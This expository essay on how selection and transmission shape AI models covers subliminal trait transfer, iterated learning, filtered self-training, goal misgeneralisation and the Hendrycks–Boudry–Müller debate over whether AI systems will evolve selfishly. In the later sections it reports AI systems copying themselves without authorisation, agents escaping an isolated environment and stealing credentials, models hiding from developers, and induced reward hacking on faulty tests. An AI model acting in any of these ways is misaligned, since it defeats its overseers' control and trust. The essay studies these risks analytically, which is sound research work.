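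Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights, and offered a theoretical explanation based on a shared starting point. For example, suppose a model has two weights, *u* and *v*, which both start at 0. Its liking for cats equals *u*, and its answer to a number question equals *u* + *v*. Training the teacher to like cats raises its *u* to 1, which also changes its number answer from 0 to 1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to give the teacher's answer. Gradient descent raises both of the student's weights to 0.5, so it acquires half the teacher's liking for cats without any training about cats. If the number answer were *v* − *u*, the teacher would answer −1, and training the student to match that would still raise its *u* to 0.5. If the student's number answers depended on other weights, the same training would not change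 its liking for cats.

Later experiments gave conflicting results on how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One model gave wolves as its answer 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time with the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the training data, but only 12.9% of the time without it.

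Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights. They used small Pythia language models, which come in several versions with different starting weights and different orders of training data. For each pairing of versions, they counted the students that became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any of the control students, which were trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

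| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 percentage points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 percentage points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 percentage points |

A shared starting model is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger. Stanton and colleagues found that sharing initial weights made no difference, but their teachers had trained from random weights and had probably moved far from their starting point. In the subliminal learning experiments, teacher and student are both slight modifications of the same trained model. This is closer to the case of the students that started near their teacher's final weights and became almost perfect copies.

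How often each number appears in a teacher's lists can carry part of its animal preference, even though the numbers' meanings are unrelated to animals. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher used each one. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, though only 5% to 36% in another family. How much of a preference a teacher passes on can also depend on how it acquired the preference. In a different set of experiments, teachers were trained to prefer bears on documents that stated the preference either at the start or at the end. Both groups developed about equally strong preferences, but those trained on documents that stated it at the start passed on much less of it.

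### Chains of learners without selection

This copying does not involve selection. With one teacher and one student, as with a single network in gradient descent, the selection term of the Price equation is zero, so any improvement of the student over its teacher comes from transmission. The selection term is also zero when a student learns from ten teachers whose outputs count equally. A developer who picks the best available teacher is selecting, but that choice comes before distillation starts.

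Copying without selection can still change a trait in a consistent direction if students become teachers in turn. Researchers who study how languages change call this process iterated learning. Each learner observes data from the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about what produced it, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied learners who start with a prior, the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any data. These learners use Bayes' rule to update the prior with the data, then choose a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain grows longer, the probability that a learner chooses a given hypothesis approaches its prior probability, provided the chain can't get stuck in one hypothesis or cycle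 forever.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Each learner sees one piece of data, which points to the previous learner's hypothesis 90% of the time and to the other 10% of the time. After data pointing to A, the probability of A is

0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.973

After data pointing to B, it is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.308

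A learner whose teacher holds A therefore adopts A with a probability of 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308, or 0.906. If the teacher holds B, the learner adopts A with a probability of 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308, or 0.374. Applying these two numbers over and over gives the chance that a learner holds A:

| Generation | If the first teacher holds A | If the first teacher holds B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
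| 1 | 0.906 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.573 |
| 3 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.766 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.799 |

Both chains settle at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. At that point, the chance of a change from A to B in one generation is 0.8 × 0.094, or 0.075, and the chance of a change from B to A is 0.2 × 0.374, which is also 0.075. The first teacher's hypothesis influences the chain only once, while the prior influences it in every generation. More reliable data would slow the change, but the chains would still settle at the same probabilities.

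Each learner had exactly one pupil, whichever hypothesis it held, so A's spread from nothing to 80% in the right-hand column doesn't show that A was fitter than B. *Neutral evolution* (2011) discusses a link that Reali and Griffiths drew between such chains and neutral evolution, the kind of drift described earlier.

Learners that always choose the most probable hypothesis behave differently. Suppose that half the data now fit A and B equally well, and that the rest favor the teacher's hypothesis 90% of the time, as before. A learner with uninformative data will always choose A, even if its prior for A is only 0.51. Pupils of teachers who hold B then adopt A 55% of the time, while pupils of teachers who hold A adopt B only 5% of the time, so 92% of learners end up holding A. The result is the same for a prior of 0.8. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution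 of language*, likewise showed that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases, and added that it can produce apparent adaptations even without natural selection.

### Language models trained on their own outputs

A neural network's counterpart to the prior is whatever makes some behaviours easier for it to learn than others, such as its design, starting weights and earlier training. The theorem applies only loosely, because real networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that ignoring this difference can lead to model collapse, in which models trained on other models' outputs gradually forget improbable events.

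Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran chains of ten generations with two language models of seven billion parameters. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. Only text passed from one generation to the next, as in iterated learning. They measured how systematically sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It also rose and then fell when the chain began with artificially regular text, so the early rise probably did not come only from removing irregularities in the original data.

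Guo and colleagues attribute the pattern to learners' biases towards simple, regular language, which first make the text more organised and then make it less varied. However, their models also generated text with a common setting that excludes the least likely tokens, which together make up the last 5% of probability. Rare expressions would therefore tend to disappear even if every student learned perfectly. The experiment is better evidence that copying without selection changes language in a consistent direction than that the models' biases alone determine that direction.

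### Selection through filtered outputs

Selection occurs if teachers who hold some hypotheses have more pupils than teachers who hold others. Griffiths and Kalish give an equation for this in a large population. If everyone has the same fitness, the shares of the hypotheses again settle at the prior. In the example with A and B, if teachers who hold B have twice as many pupils as those who hold A, B's share settles at 39% instead of 20%. Selection favours B, but the learners' bias towards A keeps B from taking over.

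Developers introduce selection by filtering a teacher's outputs before the student trains on them, usually through rejection sampling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that in this method a model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model (a network trained to score responses) ranks them, and a model then trains on the best. Meta used rejection sampling for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. According to *Llama 2* (2023), only the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, generated the responses. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) notes that the smaller versions then trained on the responses collected from the largest, which combined selection with distillation.

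The Price equation separates selection from transmission. Suppose each of a teacher's answers has a 10% chance of being right, the teacher writes 32 answers to each question, and the filter always finds a right answer if there is one. About 97% of the answers it keeps will be right. If a student trained on them then gets 40% of new answers right, the selection term is +0.87 and the transmission term is −0.57. The student is right much more often than its teacher, but much less often than the examples it learned from.

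Repeating the cycle, often called expert iteration, lets improvements accumulate. *B-STaR* (2024) distinguishes methods that restart from the original model in every round from those that continue training the latest one. Restarting carries improvements forward only through the filtered text, while continued training also carries them forward through the weights.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a filter modelled on how people use image generators. A person picks one of several images, with better images more likely to be picked, and the next model trains only on the chosen images. If the person chooses from a very large number of images, and the new model learns the distribution of the chosen images perfectly, one round of filtering changes each image's probability by the formula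 given earlier for reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength *β* = 1, and *t* rounds are equivalent to *β* = 1/*t*. Training produces this result without using rewards or rejected images.

Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the gain in each round is at least proportional to the variance of exp(*r*), where *r* is an image's reward. Selection therefore uses up the variation it depends on, as Price observed. After many rounds, only the images with the highest reward remain, in their original relative proportions. Mixing real data into every round prevents this complete loss of diversity and still raises the average reward above its starting level. The proof that diversity collapses assumes perfect learning, whereas Griffiths and Kalish's chains have imperfect learning but no filter. Actual training loops have both imperfect learning and a filter, so the student's biases can still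 affect what survives.

The type of filter matters as well as its strength. Guo and colleagues compared keeping a random 70% of passages with keeping the 70% that scored best on tests of whether a reader could recover their content. Only filtering by score sustained the systematic link between meaning and structure. A random filter reduces the amount of data but isn't selection in Price's sense.

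Filters select outputs only by the features they score. The filter in *EvolveSearch* (2025), a method for training search agents, keeps attempts with high rewards and then favours those that used their tools most often. Frequent tool use can therefore spread even where fewer calls would be enough. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), a teacher model generates several explanations of what a customer might want next. The filter keeps the one that most improves the prediction of the customer's actual choice, and rejects them all if none improves it. An explanation that merely sounds convincing would fail this test, but might well pass one based on readers' opinions.

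Traits that a filter doesn't check for can reach the student through the outputs it keeps. Cloud and colleagues filtered out everything except numbers, and the teacher's preference for cats still reached the student. If a filter selected the number lists for some other quality, the preference could hitchhike on that quality.

The standard of selection may also change as models improve. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a loop in which people choose among a model's outputs, the next model trains on their choices, and its outputs change what people prefer. It also cites work on several models that train on one another's outputs, where the effect of people's choices can strengthen, weaken or reverse.

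## Selection of whole models by developers and markets

Selection continues after training ends, now in a population of whole models. Developers release some models and abandon others, customers choose among the released ones, and other developers copy or modify the models they find useful. Some researchers expect this competition to favour models that promote their own spread in ways that harm people.

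### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the premises that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. He expects AI systems to meet Lewontin's three conditions. They will vary because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones because developers modify earlier models, imitate their rivals and reuse designs and training data. Some systems will spread more than others, perhaps because they are cheaper, more accurate or harder to switch off.

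A system is selfish in this sense if its behaviour helps its own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one that people can easily switch off and one that a company depends on for its daily operations. The company will be reluctant to switch off the second, so that system is more likely to survive. He also argues that an agent told not to get caught breaking the law will generally do better than one told never to break it, because it has more options.

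People make these choices, but Hendrycks still calls the process natural selection because competition limits what they can choose. Suppose that a less constrained model starts with 1% of the market, and that the ratio of its users to its rivals' users rises by 10% each quarter. It would have most of the market after about 12 years. If the ratio rose by 50% each quarter, it would take about three years. But if fines or bad publicity kept the ratio falling, the model would eventually disappear. The prediction therefore depends on whether weaker constraints bring a net advantage, which Lewontin's conditions don't determine.

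Hendrycks's evidence about the effects of competition is partly historical. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to neural networks, which perform better but are much harder to understand. This move shows that competition can make developers give up a safety property, but it doesn't show that competition makes models selfish.

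Hendrycks also defines selfishness very broadly. His definition covers a system that puts people out of work by automating their jobs, even if the system has no concept of a human, and one that wins people's affection by being charming. Most successful products would qualify, so it is hardly surprising that selection favours selfishness in this sense. The alarming version of the conclusion requires deception or power-seeking in particular to help systems spread, and Hendrycks notes that seeking power can sometimes reduce fitness.

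### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that this supports the prediction. Dogs meet the conditions too. They vary in temperament and inherit much of it, and for generations people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, which made many breeds docile. In their view, Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where no intelligent agent decides what reproduces.

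Under one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. AI systems count as domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

Developers guide both the variation and the selection, and Boudry and Friederich consider guided selection more important. A breeder who relies on random mutations can still produce a tame animal by choosing which animals reproduce. But if developers design each variant deliberately and then let the variants compete without supervision, the ones that spread best may not be the ones the developers wanted.

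Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

Market competition is harder to fit into this picture, because it can produce results that no company intended. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying became much safer in a competitive industry because passengers wanted safe flights, regulators enforced standards, and failures were expensive. For example, the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI failures are harder to anticipate because AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft, and that AI developers understand how their systems work much less than aircraft makers do.

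The airline example is reassuring only when customers can see the danger and are harmed by it themselves. A plane crash is public, but users may not notice that a model has misled them, and some harms fall on people who never chose the model. Hendrycks points out that a system can spread just by seeming useful.

A model might also hide its selfishness so that developers don't reject it. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a model would have to be somewhat selfish already, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers selecting against it. This is a good objection to the evolutionary argument, but Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that deception could still cause a catastrophe in some other way.

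They also agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour dominance and self-preservation if AI systems had "gone feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Even then, intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two scenarios in *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control. A small example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there without anyone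 selecting for them.

They doubt that breeders will stay in control. Farmers selected animals for traits that did not affect human control, such as fur colour. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the paper, explains that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. This is good evidence that skill alone doesn't create a desire to escape, but weaker evidence about agents that write code and operate computers, because a chess program can only play chess.

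Müller and colleagues also argue that control is already dispersed. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if its original developer selected for docility, a social media platform might select for engagement and a criminal for skill at hacking. Boudry compares this to the history of crops and dogs, which thousands of people bred without any central plan. He expects such varied preferences to make it less likely that all models will evolve towards the same selfish type, and he blames any harm on the people doing the selecting. He may be right about the blame, but a later breeder can still restore a trait that an earlier one removed.

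They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify their own code. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry classes it as breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. He is right about the selection, but the agents themselves produce the variation.

Boudry condensed his arguments into a commentary for PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July. Their *Reply to Boudry* argues that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Such failures are easy to miss. If a model fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, but the model would fail about 100 times in a million tasks after its release.

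In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This shows that selection can work without such understanding, but it doesn't answer the point about rare failures. A flawed model may run in many places at once, so it could do more harm than a single dangerous dog.

The two sides also draw different conclusions from their uncertainty. Müller and colleagues hold that regulators should plan for the worst when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. Boudry objects that excessive caution also does harm, and cites the deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented.

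### Model lineages on Hugging Face

Records of existing models give some idea of what happens when many people build new models from the same original. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They built family trees from developers' statements about which model they had started from. One IBM model had 18 children, only two of which had children of their own. The family grew to 147 models over five generations.

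Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance among fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further. They compared labels describing each model, such as its licence, languages and task, rather than the models' weights. They treated these labels as the model's DNA and considered two models similar if they shared many terms, with rare terms counting for more. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether models inherit their parents' behaviour.

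Models in the same family had more similar labels than models paired at random. However, siblings tended to resemble each other more than they resembled their parent, whereas random mutation would usually do the opposite. If two children each change 10 of their parent's 100 traits at random, they will usually differ from each other in nearly 20. If they both make the same 10 changes, they will be identical to each other. The similarity between siblings therefore suggests that developers tend to change the same things in the same direction.

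Individual traits showed the same pattern. Parent and child had different licences in 15% of about 320,000 pairs. The researchers found an order for the 20 most common licences that matched the direction of 84% of the changes, broadly from restrictive or commercial terms to more permissive ones. The stated task changed in 23% of pairs, and 95% of these changes followed a single order. Lists of supported languages shrank, often to English alone, and a child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

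The consistent direction of these changes doesn't make them guided variation. Laufer and colleagues suggest market pressures and developers' habits as explanations. Software could also explain part of the pattern, since about 30% of the derived models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". If a popular tool adds the same labels to every model, siblings will look alike whether or not the labels are useful.

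The comparisons between parents and children also measure transmission, not selection. Testing for selection would require checking whether models with certain traits leave more descendants than others. The number of descendants varies, but these figures don't show which traits cause the differences.

Still, the licences offer some support for the argument that later breeders can undo an earlier one's choices. The licence for Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same agreement. When the licence changes between a parent model and its child, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has these conditions. Other people thus removed restrictions that the original developer had tried to make heritable. Boudry would point out that people made every one of these changes.

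### Copying without human control

The domestication argument no longer applies once models reproduce without permission. Müller and colleagues say in their July reply that models can already do this. They cite a 2025 preprint in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and a 2026 preprint in which language models exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies of themselves. They add that evolution did not produce this ability.

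Copied models would evolve only if they differed in ways that their own copies inherited and that affected how many copies they left. These differences might arise if the models rewrote their own instructions or tools. The lineage would also have to keep finding computers to run on.

In 2026, a system of agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated computing environment and hacked Hugging Face. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay wrote that the agents stole credentials and set up a swarm of short-lived computing environments to avoid detection, and saw replication strategies in this behaviour. If this account is accurate, it shows that agents can act outside their developers' control, but not that some agents left more descendants because of inherited traits.

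If such a lineage did arise, attempts to remove it could make it harder to control. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 self-copying programs are good at hiding, and a clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary programs but only half of the hidden ones. About ten ordinary programs and five hidden ones survive, so the share that can hide rises from 1% to a third. Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics.

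Boudry agrees that feral systems would be very hard to eradicate, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The record of computer viruses is encouraging, but people design most of them, so it may be a poor guide to programs that can improve themselves.

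### What would settle the disagreement

Both sides think blind selection among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing such systems. The two sides disagree about how close this danger is and whether breeding will keep increasingly capable models under control.

The question about breeding depends on whether models that are harder to control leave more copies and descendants than others. In the Price equation, this is the covariance between controllability and fitness. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart's claim that models have scored better on alignment tests, which measure whether they behave as people intend. Higher scores are some evidence that developers are selecting for good behaviour. But developers also retrain models to behave better, which would raise the scores without any selection among models. The tests may also miss the rare failures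 that worry Müller and colleagues.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to judge how close a system is to evolving by itself. They would assess the whole system, including its tools and memory, for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
- Changes to its instructions, memory, tools or weights persist and pass to later versions.
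- It has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting its code or merging models.
- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, popularity or success at avoiding detection.
- It can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud computing services or robots.

Rana and Singh would require developers of powerful agents to keep records of each system's ancestry, including changes to its weights, instructions and memory. The records on Hugging Face are much less detailed. Rana and Singh would also forbid systems to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and would require tests of whether people can still shut them down in unfamiliar conditions. These rules would make an ecosystem scenario easier to detect and prevent. However, Rana and Singh give no figures for how much copying or inherited variation would make a system too dangerous to release.

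## How the kind of selection affects which traits survive

A trait can spread without helping any model succeed, whether developers breed models or markets sort them. Elliott Sober illustrated this in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a child's toy in which balls of several sizes fall through sieves with smaller and smaller holes. The smallest balls all happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom. Sober calls this selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because their size explains why they got through. Similarly, Price's prospector selected for gold and got ore that was also rich in silver.

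The distinction matters when conditions change. If someone adds small red balls to the toy, they will reach the bottom too, and anyone who expected only green balls there will be wrong.

In the toy, colour does nothing to help a ball through the holes, but in network training, two traits that always earn reward together may both help to earn it. Suppose an agent earns a reward for touching a coin that is always at the right-hand end of a level. A tendency to seek coins and a tendency to run right both earn the reward, because they produce the same moves. The reward formula refers only to the coin, but this doesn't settle which tendency the network will acquire.

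### Goals that earn the same reward

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this case with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. After training with the coin always at the right-hand end, they moved it to random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. Three maze games gave similar results:

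| Rewarded in training | What went with it | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a piece of cheese | The cheese was always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Reaching a yellow line | The goal was both yellow and a line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Keys were scarce, so collecting them paid off | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

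An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects can be misleading. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Two parts of one agent can learn different substitutes for the same goal. The agents in the CoinRun experiment had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which predicted future reward. The critic predicted the most reward when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, with or without a coin. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had learned to seek the wall, the agent should have stopped there, but it went through the wall in all 114 trials. Both parts were trained with the same reward, so the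 reward can't explain the difference between them.

Developers can separate the two goals by adding cases where they conflict, like adding small red balls to the toy. Goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

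How many such cases are enough depends on how much score an agent loses by pursuing the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still be nearly optimal if the cases that reveal the wrong goal are rare enough. Suppose the best possible score is 1 in every maze, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of them. An agent that always heads for the corner scores at least 0.99 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best score, it may stop while the agent still heads for the corner. In their experiments with ordinary training, about 10% of cases had to be revealing in two games and about 1% in a third.

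They also tested training methods that look for mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods show it more such mazes. In the corner game, all of the methods worked when 1% of cases were revealing. But the methods have to estimate the best possible score, and in the game with keys and chests, a poor estimate made one of them do worse than ordinary training.

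When nothing in training separates two features, the network's design and history influence which one it learns to pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes to reach objects such as a red cross, some with one goal and others with two in turn. They then had each agent choose between objects in 276 different pairs. The choices were consistent enough that, by giving each object a single score for each agent, they could predict which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

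They explain the choices with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level, and more salient features take a larger share of the increase. Suppose that this level is 5 and that shape gains four times as much as colour:

| Value of each feature | Cross | Ring | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
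| After training on a red cross | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After further training on a red ring | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

After the first stage, the agent would choose a blue cross over a red ring about 95% of the time, although training had rewarded the color red and the cross shape equally. In the second stage, red already contributes 1, leaving only 4 to divide between red and the ring shape. The ring shape reaches a value of 3.2, whereas training on red rings alone would have given it 4. The cross shape keeps its value of 4 although it is no longer rewarded, so the agent would still prefer a blue cross to a blue ring.

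Brown and Young observed that old preferences persisted, repeated features grew stronger, and existing preferences held back new ones. A model fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the choices of agents trained on two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained little of the overall variation. The study used one type of network and trained each agent only once.

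Their agents relied more on shape than on colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the yellow gem over the red line, so neither preference is a general rule. To predict which of two rewarded features a network will pursue, we need evidence about similar networks in similar tasks as well as the reward formula.

### Passengers in copied networks

Hitchhiking is easiest to see when a procedure copies whole networks. Suppose two networks each have one useful weight, which improves performance as it increases, and one idle weight, which doesn't affect performance during training. A population-based procedure replaces the worse network with a copy of the better one, including its idle weight. Gradient descent instead trains both networks, and one step raises each useful weight by 0.05.

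| | Useful weight | Idle weight |
|---|---|---|
| Better network | 0.9 | 5 |
| Worse network | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mean at the start | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Mean after copying the better network | 0.9 | 5 |
| Mean after one gradient step on both | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Copying doubles the mean idle weight, and the value of 0 disappears from the population. The selection term of the Price equation for the idle weight is +2.5, although there was no selection for it. Gradient descent does not change the idle weight because the slope of the loss along it is zero. Regularisation, a pressure towards simpler networks that developers often add, can still change it. If regularisation shrinks every weight by 1% at each step, an idle weight of 5 falls to about 1.8 after 100 steps.

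The direction of hitchhiking can depend on chance. If the worse network had had the idle weight of 5, copying would have lowered the mean to 0. These chance effects would average out over many separate populations, but a developer usually has only one and keeps whatever other traits the winner happened to have. Hitchhiking has a consistent direction only if something links the hitchhiking trait to success, for example if one company's models are both better at programming and more prone to flattery.

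In animals and plants, recombination limits hitchhiking. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, but recombination gradually separates them. Population-based training has no recombination because it copies all the weights at once. But a genetic algorithm that combines the weights of two parents can separate a useful weight from one that has no effect.

Evolution strategies lie between copying and gradient descent, because each new parent is a blend of all the copies. With only 30 copies, those that did well will by chance have slightly higher or lower values for an idle weight, and the parent's value shifts in the same direction. The random walk that Hoy and colleagues measured can therefore be seen as hitchhiking in many tiny steps.

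Tkachenko and colleagues trained their simulated mixture of molecules 20 times by gradient descent and 20 times by mutation and selection, all on the same task. No two runs produced the same network. Five of the strongest links recurred in most of the gradient descent runs, but only two in most of the evolutionary runs. This is consistent with evolution keeping more accidental features, but random search can also reach different solutions without hitchhiking, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Mutations also tended to weaken bonds, which removed redundant links much as regularisation does in gradient descent.

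These examples suggest that choosing among whole networks will keep more unselected traits than training each network by its gradient. A developer who fine-tunes twenty models and keeps the one that programs best also keeps its manner of giving medical advice, even if nobody tested that. However, this prediction is about weights, not behaviours. Gradients assign credit to each weight, but behaviours share weights, so a gradient step can still change behaviour that the loss never measured. The cat preference that passed between models through lists of numbers is one example.

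Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, deliberately created a passenger of this kind. They first trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on about 19,000 invented documents describing reward-hacking AI systems as consequentialist, meaning that they judge actions by their results. They then used reinforcement learning on programming problems with faulty tests that the model could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, its answers to ethical questions became significantly more consequentialist. The documents had much less effect without the cheating, and learning to cheat caused no meaningful change without the documents. The tests did not reward any ethical view, so the association in the documents had linked the two traits, as closeness on a chromosome links two genes.

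A weight that has no effect on the training examples may still affect the response to inputs that training never included. Gradient descent leaves such a weight at the value it already had, from its random start or from an earlier stage of training. A network can therefore keep unwanted traits even without hitchhiking.

### Traits that arise more often

Selection can only act on variants that appear. In *The Arrival of the Frequent* (2014), Steffen Schaper and Ard Louis studied this with models that included RNA molecules, which fold into different shapes depending on their sequence. A few shapes can each come from a great many sequences, while most can come from relatively few. Random mutation therefore finds the common shapes much sooner. In their simulations, a common shape could take over a population even when a much fitter but rarer one was possible.

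Suppose a population produces 1,000 mutants per generation. A good variant arises once in 1,000 mutations, or about once every generation, and a better one arises once in 10 million, or about once every 10,000 generations. The good variant therefore has plenty of time to take over before the better one appears. It only has to be fitter than its actual competitors, not the fittest variant possible. The better one might still replace it eventually, unless the good one's descendants can't evolve into it.

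In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021), Chris Mingard and colleagues asked whether something similar happens in neural networks. They treated two networks as having the same function if both gave the same answers to a set of test examples. For each function, they compared how often stochastic gradient descent arrived at it with how common it would be among networks with random weights that happened to fit the training data. The two probabilities were strongly correlated across several network designs and data sets, over many orders of magnitude.

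If 990 of every 1,000 random networks that fit the data classified a new example as a cat and 10 classified it as a dog, gradient descent would be expected to end with "cat" most of the time. "Cat" would have no advantage in the loss, since all the networks fit the training data equally well. It would be more common because more settings of the weights produce it, which makes it easier to find. Selection for mutational robustness, described earlier, also favours broad regions, but it does so because damaged copies survive there.

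The correlation doesn't prove that gradient descent works like random sampling. Random weights so rarely fit even a modest data set that Mingard and colleagues mostly had to use a mathematical approximation to estimate the probability under random sampling. They also found that the details of the training method had smaller effects on the result.

Later studies tested the idea more directly on small problems and reached different conclusions. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained networks without gradients, partly by trying random weights until some fitted the data. These networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein (2024) compared randomly sampled networks with ones trained by gradient descent as they increased width and depth.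 Greater width improved generalisation only in the networks trained by gradient descent, so they attributed this benefit to the training method. Greater depth affected both kinds similarly, making them generalise worse.

The supply of functions therefore explains only part of what gradient descent finds. This explanation is also harder to apply to a language model already trained on a large collection of text, because its weights and its mixture of behaviours are far from random when reinforcement learning begins. Brown and Young's agents show the same problem on a small scale, since what they learned to pursue in the second stage depended on the first.

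### The behavioural selection model

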